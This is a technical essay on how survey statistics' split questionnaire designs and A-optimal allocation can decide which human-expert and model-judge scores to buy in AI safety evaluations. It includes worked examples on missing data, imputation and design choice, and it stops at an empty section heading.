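# Splitting costly safety evaluations across items and evaluators: A-optimal allocation under a budget, and where its assumptions fail

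## Split questionnaires, incomplete scores and the cost of safety evaluation

Survey statisticians use split questionnaire designs to shorten long interviews without dropping any question. Each respondent answers only some of the questions, chosen at random with known probabilities, and a statistical model compensates for the missing answers. AI safety evaluators have a similar problem when they want human experts and AI models to score thousands of responses on several criteria but may not be able to afford every score. One rule for choosing a design is A-optimality, which selects the design that minimizes the sum of the variances of the final estimates.

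### What the money buys

In a safety evaluation, an item is one prompt together with an AI system's response to it, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's email account and the system's reply. (Survey papers use "item" to mean a question.) Evaluators answer one or more questions about each item, such as whether the response gives dangerous instructions or encourages the user to go ahead. An evaluator may be a person or an AI model, usually called a model judge. A score is one evaluator's answer to one question about one item. Reference scores come from the evaluator whose judgement the study is meant to measure, usually a human expert.

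In an invented example, a study has 2,000 items with four questions each, and an expert paid $60 an hour needs three minutes per score. All 8,000 scores would take 400 hours and cost $24,000. A model judge at one cent a score would score the same questions for $80, with whatever errors it makes. With $12,000, the study can buy half of the expert scores. The expert could score (1) all four questions on 1,000 items, (2) two questions on every item, with the pair varying from item to item, or (3) the most worrying question on every item and the other three on a third of the items. These plans cost about the same, ignoring the time an expert saves on a second question about an item already read, but they differ in precision.

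*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) instead used a model judge to score every response and people to score a small sample. The benchmark has 500 prompts, each in 12 languages, on caste, religion, health, politics and other subjects sensitive in South Asia. Ten AI models answered all 6,000 versions, producing 60,000 responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled every response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them, a 5 percent sample balanced across harm categories, languages and models.

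By Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), the model judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other, at about 0.64 compared with 0.67. The judge's kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, and from 0.56 on deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. In a separate check of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. If those 400 were representative, which a stratified sample need not be, the judge's overall unsafe rate of 18.7 percent would be about 4.5 points too low.

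The human scores in this study served to audit the model judge, whose scores still determine the published safety rates. Spread over 9 categories, 12 languages and 10 models, 3,000 human scores come to fewer than three per combination. That is enough to estimate overall agreement, but far too few to assess one model on hate speech in Odia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give no price or time per score, so it is hard to tell whether a different selection of 3,000 scores, or a different number, would have been better value.

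### From classroom tests to split questionnaires

Educational testers faced the same shortage in the 1950s. They had more questions than one pupil could answer in a lesson, and they wanted to measure the performance of a population, not give each child a mark. Gonzalez and Eltinge, in *Multiple Matrix Sampling*, trace the solution to Turnbull, Ebel and Lord at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. The matrix is a table with a row for each pupil and a column for each question, and the tester samples cells from it, so each pupil answers only some of the questions. Shorter tests also made schools more willing to take part, and pupils with different papers could not copy from each other.

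According to *BIB Spiraling*, from the American Institutes for Research, Frederic Lord showed in 1962 that the standard error of a population's estimated success rate is smaller when many people answer one question each than when fewer people answer many. Intuitively, a pupil's second answer partly repeats the information in the first. But finding pupils is expensive, so in practice each pupil answers a limited block of questions, and the blocks overlap.

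*Example of a BIB Design*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), shows how blocks of questions overlap in the national school assessment. Five blocks go into ten booklets of two blocks each, so that each pair of blocks appears in exactly one booklet. The assessment still pairs blocks in this way, and it takes each student about an hour and a half, according to NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design*.

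The modern split questionnaire dates from 1995, when Trivellore Raghunathan and James Grizzle applied the idea to a cancer-risk survey whose interview took half an hour and sometimes fifty minutes. Matrix sampling chooses each person's questions at random. According to *Split Questionnaire Design Literature Review* (Cooney, Creel and colleagues, 2020), Raghunathan and Grizzle's method differs because they restricted the random choice. They required that every pair of questions be given together to some of the respondents. A small design that meets this requirement has a core block for everyone plus blocks A, B and C, with A and B on one form, A and C on another, and B and C on a third.

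Later papers differ in how strictly they require every pair of items to be observed together. Raghunathan (2010), in *Split Questionnaire Designs for Consumer Expenditure Survey*, says the 1995 design aimed to estimate means and the covariance matrix from the observed data, which requires observing every pair together. Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, call this the ideal. Rässler, Koller and Mäenpää (2002), in *A Split Questionnaire Survey Design applied to German Media and Consumer Surveys*, require it only for combinations intended for analysis.

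The rule follows from how covariance is computed. Covariance measures whether two columns rise and fall together. It is the average, over rows, of the product of the two scores' distances above or below their column means. A row with only one score has no product, so if no row has both, the data contain no information about the association, however many rows there are. Suppose experts find dangerous instructions in 20 percent of one set of items and encouragement in 20 percent of another. The scores would look the same whether the two faults always occur together (a correlation of 1) or never do (a correlation of −0.25). Statisticians call this non-identification. Each column's mean can still be estimated from that column alone, but one column cannot make the estimate of the other's mean more precise unless the correlation comes from an earlier data set.

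Researchers shortened questionnaires both to save money and to get better answers. Peytchev and Peytcheva used a web survey that had randomly placed questions on diet and exercise either early (2.7 minutes in, on average) or late (10.2 minutes). People averaged 4.63 on a seven-point scale when asked early whether they ate as many vegetables as they should, and 3.92 when asked late. To imitate a split design, the researchers deleted a random third of the early answers and had a model fill them in. The bias averaged 0.06 points over six questions, compared with 0.39 for the late placement. This comparison favored the imitated split design, because the answers it kept came from the same early answers used as the standard of truth, so the gap between early and late is the more solid finding. An expert who reads harmful text all day may well tire too, though we can't estimate by how much from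 a web survey on diet.

### Why a score is missing

A split design leaves some scores missing on purpose, and whether this causes problems depends on why they are missing. Statisticians call scores missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to any value, missing at random when it depends only on recorded values, and missing not at random when it depends on the missing values themselves. Despite its name, the second category does not require randomness, since a fixed rule based on recorded values can decide which scores are missing.

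This example has six items and two questions about each item, both scored from 0 to 10. The questions are how dangerous the instructions are and how strongly the response encourages the user. An expert has scored danger for all six items. The table gives the encouragement scores a full study would have found, then the scores that remain under each kind of missingness.

| Item | Danger | Encouragement, complete | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
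|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | – | 7 | – |
| Mean of the scores present | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Estimate using the danger column | | | 4.25 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

In the fourth column, a lottery picked three items. Their mean of 3 is off only by chance, since the means of all twenty possible three-item draws average exactly 4. In the fifth column, the planner asked about encouragement only where danger was 6 or more. The mean is now much too high, but the analyst has the danger scores and can adjust for them. In the last column, the evaluator skipped every response with an encouragement score of 5 or more because it was upsetting to read. The analyst cannot detect this from the remaining scores, and the correction that works for the other two columns removes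 only part of the error.

When a split questionnaire assigns items at random, the gaps it leaves in the scores are harmless. Random assignment does not control the gaps that evaluators add themselves. The annotators for Pattnayak and Chowdhuri could skip items or withdraw altogether. This is a sensible protection for people reading abuse, but it could mean that whether a score is missing depends on how severe the response is.

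### Borrowing strength from a correlated column

The bottom row of the table comes from a regression line, the straight line that best predicts encouragement from danger among the items with both scores. In the lottery column the line has a slope of 0.75, so each extra point of danger goes with three quarters of a point of encouragement. The three items in the draw have an average danger of 3.33, while all six average 5. The draw was too mild, by 1.67 points of danger, and the analyst raises the estimate to match:

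3 + 0.75 × (5 − 3.33) = 4.25

The true mean is 4, so the correction reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. Three points are far too few to fit a line in practice, and with some draws the correction increases the error. Survey statisticians call the technique borrowing strength, because the danger scores on items 2, 5 and 6 help to estimate mean encouragement even though nobody scored encouragement on those items.

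How much they help depends on the correlation. Let *n* rows have the danger score, let a random *m* of them also have the encouragement score, and write *σ*² for the variance of encouragement scores and *ρ* for the correlation between the columns. When *m* is large and the relation is roughly a straight line, the variance of the estimated mean is about

*σ*² × [(1 − *ρ*²)/*m* + *ρ*²/*n*]

instead of *σ*²/*m*. The correlation enters as a square, which is bad news for modest correlations. With 2,000 danger scores and 1,000 encouragement scores, a correlation of 0.9 makes the 1,000 worth about 1,680. At 0.6 they are worth 1,220, and at 0.3 only about 1,050.

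In a full split design, every column has gaps that are filled using other columns, and it helps fill theirs. Gonzalez and Eltinge report results for twelve proportions in the 1995 cancer-risk data. Filling the gaps with a model gave smaller standard errors than using only the available answers for all twelve, though larger ones than the full questionnaire. Raghunathan and Grizzle also advised putting strongly related questions into different blocks, so that when one is missing, its best predictor is usually present.

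Rässler and colleagues tested that advice on a German survey about television and advertising. They compared the advised split with a random split and with the worst split they could make, which grouped related questions together. The worst split did significantly worse, but they found almost no difference between the other two. Correlations between blocks were weak in both, averaging 0.27 under the advised split and 0.24 under the random one. By the formula above, a single predictor with a correlation of 0.27 cuts the variance by less than 4 percent when half the scores are missing. Several predictors together can do better, but if safety questions are as weakly related as these, a carefully designed split will gain little over a random one.

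Some questions can't be split well, whatever their correlations. Rässler and colleagues give the example of questions about owning a PC, a home computer and a laptop. Leaving one out changes the answers to the others, because many people don't keep the categories apart. An expert asked only whether a response encourages harm might likewise count dangerous instructions as encouragement.

### Choosing by the sum of the variances

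To compare designs before buying any scores, a planner needs a number for each design. The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean if someone repeated the study many times with fresh rows, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. Two estimates also have a covariance, because their errors may be related. Four column means have four variances and six covariances, which form a square table called the covariance matrix of the estimates. The information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the means, and its inverse approximates the covariance matrix. Each row adds to the information matrix by an amount that depends on the row's pattern, meaning which columns have scores. A planner who can guess the columns' variances and correlations, usually from a pilot, can therefore work out a design's precision in advance.

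A matrix is still not a single number, and statisticians boil it down in several ways:

- A-optimality: make the sum of the variances as small as possible.
- D-optimality: make the determinant of the covariance matrix, and with it the volume of the joint confidence region, as small as possible.
- E-optimality: make the worst-estimated combination of the means as precise as possible.

These criteria can disagree. Suppose one design gives two uncorrelated estimates with variances 2 and 2, and another gives variances 1 and 3.5. The first design has the smaller sum (4 against 4.5) and the smaller maximum (2 against 3.5). The second has the smaller determinant (3.5 against 4), which is the product of the variances when the estimates are uncorrelated. A-optimality is practical because its total is easy to interpret and a planner can give some variances more weight than others.

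*A-Optimal Split Questionnaire Designs for Multivariate Continuous Variables* (Jang, Zhu and Yu, 2022) applies this criterion to split questionnaires. If each respondent answers two of four questions, there are six possible patterns. The method chooses the probability of each pattern to minimise the summed variance, using variances and correlations from an earlier survey. Its designs beat the baselines in simulations and on a 2016 American survey of pet ownership.

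Earlier work on split questionnaires assumed that every question costs the same and that answers are continuous. In a safety evaluation, an expert's score may cost hundreds of times as much as a model judge's, many answers are yes or no with yes being rare, and evaluators who share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have published an A-optimal split questionnaire for AI safety scores. Because many of the assumptions behind the method come from household surveys, it is unclear whether minimising summed variance can be used to choose which human and model scores to buy.

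## Deciding what counts as a respondent, a question and a target

A survey table has a row for each respondent and a column for each question. In the pet survey that Jang and colleagues used, the rows are 8,147 households and the columns are 12 amounts spent on dogs and cats. The households are a sample from a larger population, and another sample would contain different ones. The 12 questions don't represent any larger set of questions, and the aim is to estimate the mean answer to each.

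A safety evaluation has at least four dimensions: AI systems, items, questions and evaluators. Calculating a design requires flattening these into rows and columns. A useful test is whether another team repeating the study would draw a dimension afresh. If so, it belongs in the rows, because the variance of a column mean measures how much that mean would change with new rows. Otherwise, it belongs in the columns. If two dimensions would be drawn afresh, such as items and evaluators, the simple formula counts only one source of error and makes the estimates look too precise.

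### Arrangement 1: items as rows

Here each row is an item drawn at random from a larger set, such as all the responses a system gave last month. The questions and evaluators are fixed. A column is either a question or a question paired with an evaluator, so "dangerous instructions, according to the expert" and "dangerous instructions, according to the model judge" are separate columns. The mean of the first is the share of last month's responses that the expert would call dangerous.

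With *k* columns, the covariance matrix has *k*(*k* + 1)/2 distinct entries. A study with 2,000 items, four questions, one expert and one model judge has eight columns, which gives 36 entries to estimate and 250 rows per column. The pet survey has 78 entries and 679 rows per column. Both tables have many more rows than columns, as survey theory assumes.

Random rows are harder to get than the layout implies, because many benchmarks are lists of prompts that people wrote rather than sampled from a population. A planner can still choose at random which of the listed items the expert scores, but the mean then describes the benchmark and may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

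### Arrangement 2: evaluators as rows

Transposing the table makes the evaluators random and the items fixed. The mean of a column is then the average verdict of a population of evaluators on one item. This is the right layout for learning what the public thinks of a dozen particular responses.

Estimating the covariance matrix from the sample is unreliable when there are many items. In one data set described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. With conversations as columns, the covariance matrix has 350 × 351 / 2 = 61,425 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 123 rows. The sample estimate also has no inverse. Once the analyst subtracts the column means, the rows can vary in at most 122 independent directions, and an invertible matrix would need 350. Some weighted combinations of conversations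 therefore have a sample variance of exactly zero, and a formula that divides by variances treats them as perfectly known. Avoiding this would require at least 351 raters.

The formula that Jang and colleagues use inverts only the part of the matrix for the columns in a pattern, so giving each rater 20 conversations could avoid division by zero. The designer would still have to choose among roughly 10³² patterns using correlations from 123 people. The same ratings are much easier to handle with conversations as rows. Averaging over raters then leaves 350 rows, one column for each of 16 safety questions, and 136 distinct covariance entries.

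### Arrangement 3: AI systems as rows

Researchers who predict benchmark scores usually put AI systems in the rows. The columns are then prompts rather than items, because an item includes one system's response. A column's mean is the average score of a population of systems on one prompt, which few people want to know. The useful results are the predicted scores for the missing cells and each system's average across its row.

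Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, used a table of scores with 30 systems as rows and 200 texts to summarize as columns, or 0.15 rows per column. A covariance matrix for the texts would have 20,100 distinct entries. Robertson instead assumed that each score is roughly the system's ability minus the text's difficulty, which takes only 230 numbers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's typical error on held-out cells was 0.117 when it was fitted to a third of the cells and 0.111 when it was fitted to 80 percent. The two fits ranked the systems almost identically.

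This large saving depends on the additive assumption. The scores measured how well a model judge could tell a system's responses from those of the other systems, and safety scores may not fit the assumption as well. Robertson also built the 30 systems for the study, making some deliberately distorted or lazy, so they don't represent any wider population of systems. Every system had scores on at least three prompts, so the method fills in missing scores for known systems rather than predicting scores for new ones.

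### One incomplete table, written out twice

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, collected scores for helpfulness, rather than safety, on conversations about Microsoft's cloud software. Five dialogue systems each held a conversation with a simulated user on each of 50 randomly drawn topics, which gave 250 conversations. For each conversation, three human judges assigned at random from a pool of 24 answered nine questions on a scale of 1 to 4. Most pairings of judge and conversation therefore have no scores, as would also be true in a safety study.

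The version used by Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marformer*, has 225 conversations, with scores from up to three of the 24 human judges and from one model judge, GPT-4o-mini. The human part of the table is about 12.5 percent full and the model part is complete. With items as rows, the block for a single question looks like this, where a dot is a score. (The counts are real, but the placing of the dots is invented.)

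| Conversation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | … | Judge 24 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● | – | ● | … | ● | ● |
| 2 | – | ● | – | … | – | ● |
| 3 | ● | – | – | … | ● | ● |
| … | | | | | | |
| 225 | – | – | ● | … | – | ● |

Eight more blocks, one for each remaining question, go to the right. With evaluators as rows, the same block becomes:

| Judge | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | … | Conversation 225 |
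|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● | – | ● | … | – |
| 2 | – | ● | – | … | – |
| 3 | ● | – | – | … | ● |
| … | | | | | |
| 24 | ● | – | ● | … | – |

The second layout excludes the model judge because it isn't drawn from a population of human judges. Both layouts use the same human scores, but the statistical problem is very different. The middle column below shows a compromise that keeps items as rows and pools the human judges, so each question has one human column and one model column.

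| | Items as rows, every judge separate | Items as rows, human judges pooled | Evaluators as rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Conversations | Conversations, and which judges score them | Human judges |
| Fixed | Questions and judges | Questions and the pool of judges | Questions and conversations |
| Mean estimated | One judge's average on one question | The pool's average on one question | The human average for one conversation and question |
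| Rows | 225 | 225 | 24 |
| Columns | 9 × 25 = 225 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 × 225 = 2,025 |
| Rows per column | 1 | 12.5 | 0.012 |
| Distinct covariance entries | 25,425 | 171 | 2,051,325 |
| Human scores in each human column | About 28 | Up to 675 | Up to 3 |

Putting items in the rows isn't enough by itself. If every judge has a column, two human judges have only two or three conversations in common on average, far too few to estimate a correlation. With evaluators in the rows, about two thirds of pairs of conversations have no judge in common, so the covariance of those pairs can't be estimated.

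Pooling solves the counting problem but adds noise. Hashemi and colleagues built a model that predicts each judge's overall satisfaction from a model judge's answers. When they removed its judge-specific parts, the typical error on real users' conversations rose from 0.42 to 0.60 on the four-point scale. The judges are clearly not interchangeable, so the scores in a pooled column depend partly on which judge happened to score which item.

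Each judge answered all nine questions, so apart from lost records, a row has either all of a judge's answers or none of them. That would make the table a decent pilot for a study that splits the questions, since every pair of questions was answered together hundreds of times. However, the random draw was of 50 topics, and the five conversations on a topic probably resemble each other, so a cautious planner would count only 50 independent rows.

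### How the target changes the design

Even with the layout settled, "the human score" can mean several things. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging over a fixed set of trusted judges, but note that lawyers searching for relevant documents may prefer the highest score, to catch anything that even one judge would flag. A safety team might similarly fail an item when any of three experts objects. The target then depends on all three scores together, and a design that assigns one expert per item can't measure it without strong assumptions. The team can save money by no longer scoring an item once one expert objects.

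**A failure rate per harm category.** Suppose each item in a large stock belongs to one of four categories, which make up 70, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the stock, and the budget covers 1,000 expert scores. Assume that scores have the same variance *σ*² in every category. A proportional sample has 700, 150, 100 and 50 items. The variance of the overall rate is then 0.0010*σ*², and the variances of the four category rates add up to 0.038*σ*². With 250 items from each category, that sum falls to 0.016*σ*², but the variance of the overall rate roughly doubles to 0.0021*σ*². The better design therefore depends on whether the target is the overall rate or the four category rates. Because each item belongs to only one category, scores from one category can't fill gaps in another the way correlated columns can.

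When the target is the difference between two systems, it is best to make each prompt a row and each system a column. The two systems often fail on the same prompts, so when both answer the same set, part of the sampling error cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two systems' variances minus twice their covariance.

The ordinary A-optimality criterion leaves out the covariance. The table below compares three ways to allocate 1,000 scores across two systems, assuming that each system's scores have a variance of 1 and that the two systems' scores on the same prompt have a known correlation of 0.6.

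| Design | Sum of the two variances | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same 500 prompts for both systems | 0.0040 | 0.0016 |
| 500 prompts for one system, 500 others for the other | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 222 shared prompts, and 278 more for each system | 0.0036 | 0.0024 |

The last design minimizes the sum, but its variance for the difference is 50 percent higher than with fully shared prompts. Jang and colleagues point out that the criterion also works for linear combinations of the means, so the planner can minimize the variance of the difference instead.

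For a pass-or-fail decision, such as releasing a system only if its failure rate is below 2 percent, precision matters only near that threshold. A system that fails on 30 of its first 200 items doesn't need another 1,800 expert scores. Singh and colleagues describe the standard way to calculate what another score is worth, called the value of information. It is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the new score. A score is worth buying if that difference exceeds its cost.

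As an invented example, suppose that releasing an unsafe system costs 100, holding back a safe one costs 20, and the team puts the chance that the system is unsafe at 10 percent. Releasing has an expected loss of 10 and holding back one of 18, so the team would release. An extra audit would flag 80 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team holds back flagged systems and releases the rest, its expected loss is

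0.9 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8

and the audit is worth 10 − 3.8 = 6.2. Had the team started at a 60 percent chance of danger, even a clean audit would have left that chance at 25 percent. Holding back would still be the cheaper choice, and the audit would be worth nothing.

This rule collects scores in stages, using the scores already collected to choose the next ones, whereas a split questionnaire fixes all the patterns in advance. The missing scores are then missing at random, but not completely at random, so plain column averages can be misleading. The calculation also depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and Singh and colleagues warn that an overconfident model will produce a wrong estimate of the next score's value. It makes sense to estimate the value of scores in batches, because adding one score to a thousand will rarely change the decision, even when adding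 two hundred might.

### A procedure for choosing

For most safety evaluations the steps below lead to items as rows. Later sections use that arrangement unless they say otherwise.

1. Write the result as a sentence before buying any scores, for example "The expert would call 3 percent of the system's responses to last month's users dangerous." The things being counted (responses) are the rows. Whatever the sentence names (the expert, the system, dangerousness) is fixed.
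2. Find a list from which to draw the rows at random. If the only list is a benchmark, put the benchmark's name in the sentence.
3. If the sentence compares systems, make each prompt a row and give each system its own columns.
4. Count the columns and the covariance entries, then count how many pilot rows have both scores for each pair of columns. If many pairs have only a handful, pool evaluators or drop questions. Otherwise, adopt a simpler model like Robertson's and test it on scores held back for the purpose.
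5. Choose what to minimize: the variances of the category rates, the variance of a difference, or the expected cost of a wrong decision.

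## Finding the A-optimal split when every score costs the same

After settling the rows and columns, a planner has to decide which columns to score together and how often. Jang and colleagues search all possible pattern probabilities for the set with the smallest summed variance. Earlier papers mostly used such criteria to compare a few ready-made designs. For example, Gonzalez and Eltinge compared five designs in 2008 but did not search for a better one.

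The basic version of the method makes strong assumptions:

- The scores follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several columns).
- Every score costs the same.
- Every row gets the same number of scores.
- The rows are a simple random sample, independent of each other, and all draw from the same pattern probabilities.
- A pilot gives good estimates of the columns' variances and correlations.

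Safety scores violate at least the first two assumptions. But the equal-cost case is the easiest to calculate, and it shows where most of the savings come from.

### From patterns to a summed variance

Eight columns allow 255 patterns. If each row gets exactly two scores, only the 28 pairs remain. For each pair, the planner inverts *S*, the covariance matrix of the two scored columns. When both columns have variance 1 and their correlation is *r*, the inverse has 1/(1 − *r*²) on its diagonal and −*r*/(1 − *r*²) elsewhere. A correlation of 0.8 gives 2.78 and −2.22, and a correlation of 0.4 gives 1.19 and −0.48.

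These numbers measure the information that one row adds about the two means. The row adds nothing directly about the other six, so the planner writes the four numbers into an 8 × 8 table at the positions of the scored columns and puts zeros everywhere else. In matrix notation this is *T*′*S*⁻¹*T*, where *T* is a small matrix of zeros and ones that selects the scored columns. The rest takes three steps:

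1. Multiply each pattern's table by the pattern's probability and add up the tables. The result is the average information from one row.
2. Invert it.
3. Add up the diagonal, an operation called the trace and written tr.

As a single formula, with *P*ⱼ for the probability of pattern *j*, the criterion is

tr{ [ Σⱼ *P*ⱼ *T*ⱼ′ *S*ⱼ⁻¹ *T*ⱼ ]⁻¹ }

Dividing it by the number of rows gives the approximate sum of the variances of the eight means. The approximation improves as the number of rows grows.

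The criterion is convex in the probabilities, which means that mixing two designs never gives a worse value than the average of their two values. A search that can't find any improvement nearby has therefore found the best design overall.

### Eight columns on two topics

Jang and colleagues work through a case with two topics of four questions each. In a safety evaluation, four might be about dangerous instructions and four about privacy. Suppose every column has variance 1, and the correlation is 0.8 between questions on the same topic and 0.4 between questions on different topics. All same-topic pairs are then interchangeable, as are all cross-topic pairs, so the 28 probabilities reduce to one number, the share of rows that get a same-topic pair.

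To compare designs at the same total number of scores, the table below multiplies the criterion by the number of scores per row. Dividing an entry by the total number of scores gives the summed variance. A column's mean is its topic's average plus a departure from that average, so the table also splits each total into a part for the topic averages and a part for the departures. The table's last column gives the number of independent scores that would estimate a column's mean as precisely as 1,000 scores per column do under the design.

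| Design | Departures from topic averages | Topic averages | Total | Worth of 1,000 scores per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight columns on every row | 9.6 | 54.4 | 64.0 | 1,000 |
| Cross-topic pairs only | 40.3 | 16.0 | 56.3 | 1,140 |
| Same-topic pairs only | 13.6 | 28.8 | 42.4 | 1,510 |
| Random pairs (43 percent same-topic) | 21.9 | 19.1 | 41.0 | 1,560 |
| Optimal pairs (69 percent same-topic) | 17.2 | 22.1 | 39.3 | 1,630 |

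With 8,000 scores, a planner can score 1,000 items completely or 4,000 items on two questions each. Compared with complete scoring, using random pairs of questions cuts the summed variance by 36 percent, from 0.0080 to 0.0051. Optimizing the pairs cuts it by another 4 percent, to 0.0049, so a planner who skipped the optimization would still get most of the gain. Any share of same-topic pairs between 60 and 80 percent gives a summed variance within 1 percent of the minimum.

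The two middle columns show why the optimum is a mixture. When scores on two questions have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a variance of only 0.4, compared with 1.2 when the correlation is 0.4. Same-topic pairs are therefore good for comparing questions within a topic. But the two scores largely repeat each other, and their sum has a variance of 3.6 rather than 2.8, so these pairs are worse for estimating the topic's overall level. Scoring all eight columns is the extreme case. It gives excellent comparisons between questions but covers only a quarter as many items as pairs do, so the topic averages are estimated less precisely.

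The number of scores per row matters more than the choice among good patterns. One score per row gives 64.0 because no row connects two columns, and a complete questionnaire gives the same value. Random sets of four give 42.6, only slightly worse than random pairs. An expert who has read a long response could therefore answer four questions about it instead of two with little loss of precision.

### Getting the gain out of the data

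The lower totals in the table assume that the analyst uses maximum likelihood, which finds the means and covariances that make the observed scores most probable. If the analyst averaged each column instead, all five designs would give 64.0, because the variance of a column average depends only on how many scores the column has.

When scores are missing from the table, these values usually have no direct formula, and Jang and colleagues use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the means and covariances and calculates the expected value of each missing score from the known scores in the same row. For example, if an item scores one standard deviation above average on the first question, and the first and second questions have a correlation of 0.8, its expected score on the second is 0.8 standard deviations above average. The algorithm then recalculates the means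 and covariances from the completed table, adding back the uncertainty that the predictions leave out (in this example, a variance of 0.36 per missing score). It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Multiple imputation is the usual alternative in surveys. Instead of the expected value, the software draws a plausible value at random for each gap, and it does this several times to produce several completed tables. The analyst calculates the mean in each table and averages the results. Cooney and colleagues give the rule for the variance, which is due to Donald Rubin:

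total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

Here *M* is the number of completed tables, *W* is the average of the variances calculated within them, and *B* is the variance of the estimate across tables.

In an invented example, five completed tables give mean danger scores of 3.1, 3.4, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.3, each with a variance of 0.04. The estimate is their average, 3.3. The variance between the tables is 0.025, so the total variance is 0.04 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.07 and the standard error is 0.26. An analyst who treated every score in one completed table as real would report a standard error of 0.20. Rässler and colleagues had to deliver a single table because their clients' media-planning software couldn't handle several, and standard errors calculated from such a table are too small.

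Maximum likelihood estimates the means directly, without the random noise of imputation draws. Multiple imputation produces complete tables that colleagues can analyze with ordinary software. With many rows and the same model, the two should give nearly the same means. Both can improve on column averages only when the columns correlate, as *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) notes for a sample split in two.

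The choice of imputation model can matter more than the choice between the methods. In *General-purpose imputation of planned missing social survey data* (2022), Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf tested many models on split questionnaires. A plain multivariate normal model, which treats answer categories as numbers, performed well. Classification trees, models with many predictors and models built for categorical data led to strong biases. This mildly supports assuming normality when estimating means, though ordinary survey answers are rarely as lopsided as the rates of serious harms.

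Means are also easier to recover than relationships between questions. When Rässler and colleagues filled in the missing answers in their television survey, the averages were accurate, but the joint distribution of two split questions differed significantly from the truth far more often than chance would explain. They attributed this to weak correlations and the small number of people who had answered both questions.

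### Why survey designers spread each topic out

The optimal design above gives same-topic pairs 69 percent of the rows, compared with 43 percent by chance. Raghunathan and Grizzle seem to advise the opposite, since they put strongly related questions into different modules (fixed blocks of questions that a respondent is given either whole or not at all).

Good evidence supports their advice. Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf (2025), in *Composition of core modules and item allocation in split questionnaire designs*, used 61 questions answered by 4,061 members of a German online panel. Every simulated respondent kept a core module of 11 questions about characteristics such as age and education. The researchers divided the other 50 questions, ten on each of five topics, into five modules and gave each simulated respondent three. They deleted the remaining answers, filled the gaps by multiple imputation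 and repeated the process 1,023 times with samples of 2,000.

They then compared 268 estimated percentages with the true ones. With one topic per module, 32.5 percent of the estimates were off by more than a quarter of a percentage point on average. Adding the most informative question from each topic to the core module reduced this to 24.6 percent. It was about 14 percent when they assigned questions to modules at random, with or without the larger core. Errors of this size are small for most purposes, but single-topic modules also produced more large errors.

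GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) points out that single-topic modules do badly because a respondent who misses one question also misses its best predictors. The pairs in the eight-column example avoid this problem because they overlap. The first question on dangerous instructions appears with the second in some rows and with the third or fourth in others. Each question needs plenty of rows where other questions on its topic have scores and it doesn't, which single-topic modules don't provide. It also needs some rows where it appears with those questions, so that the analyst can learn how they compare, and cross-topic pairs don't provide these.

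The same eight columns and correlations can reproduce the survey rule. Number the questions 1 to 4 on the first topic and 5 to 8 on the second, put them into four modules of two, and give each row two modules chosen at random:

| How the four-column patterns arise | Total, at equal numbers of scores |
|---|---|
| Same-topic modules: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8 | 46.9 |
| Spread-out modules: 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8 | 42.3 |
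| No modules, any four columns at random | 42.6 |

Spreading the topics now does better by about 10 percent. It hardly differs from choosing columns at random, which fits what Rässler and colleagues found in their survey. A planner who must use fixed modules should follow the survey advice, while one who can give each item its own combination of questions can use the optimal pairs. If each row gets only one module, the total is 64.0 whatever the modules contain.

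The two lines of research also use different measures. Axenfeld and colleagues looked mainly at average deviations, which include bias from an imperfect imputation model, and found the differences in variance harder to see. A-optimality is based only on variance, calculated as if the model were correct. A design with a slightly larger calculated variance could still be the safer choice if its estimates depend less on the model.

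Another reason to keep a topic together is that survey respondents answer more easily when they don't have to jump between subjects. NCSES, the US agency for science statistics, therefore compared a split by topic with one that moved some questions according to their correlations in its *Split Questionnaire Design Final Report*, and warned that a purely statistical split could be too hard for respondents to follow. Axenfeld and colleagues suggest keeping the questions in their original order and leaving out the ones a person doesn't get. This should also work for safety evaluators, because their questions all concern the response in front of them.

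When there are few questions on a topic, a planner should spread them across modules by hand. *A novel item-allocation procedure for the three-form planned missing data design* (Lang, Moore and Grandfield, 2020) recommends random assignment as a simple approximation to deliberate spreading, but has direct evidence only for sets of at least 12 related questions. With four questions on a topic, a random draw can easily put two or three of them in the same module.

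### How the gain grows with the questionnaire

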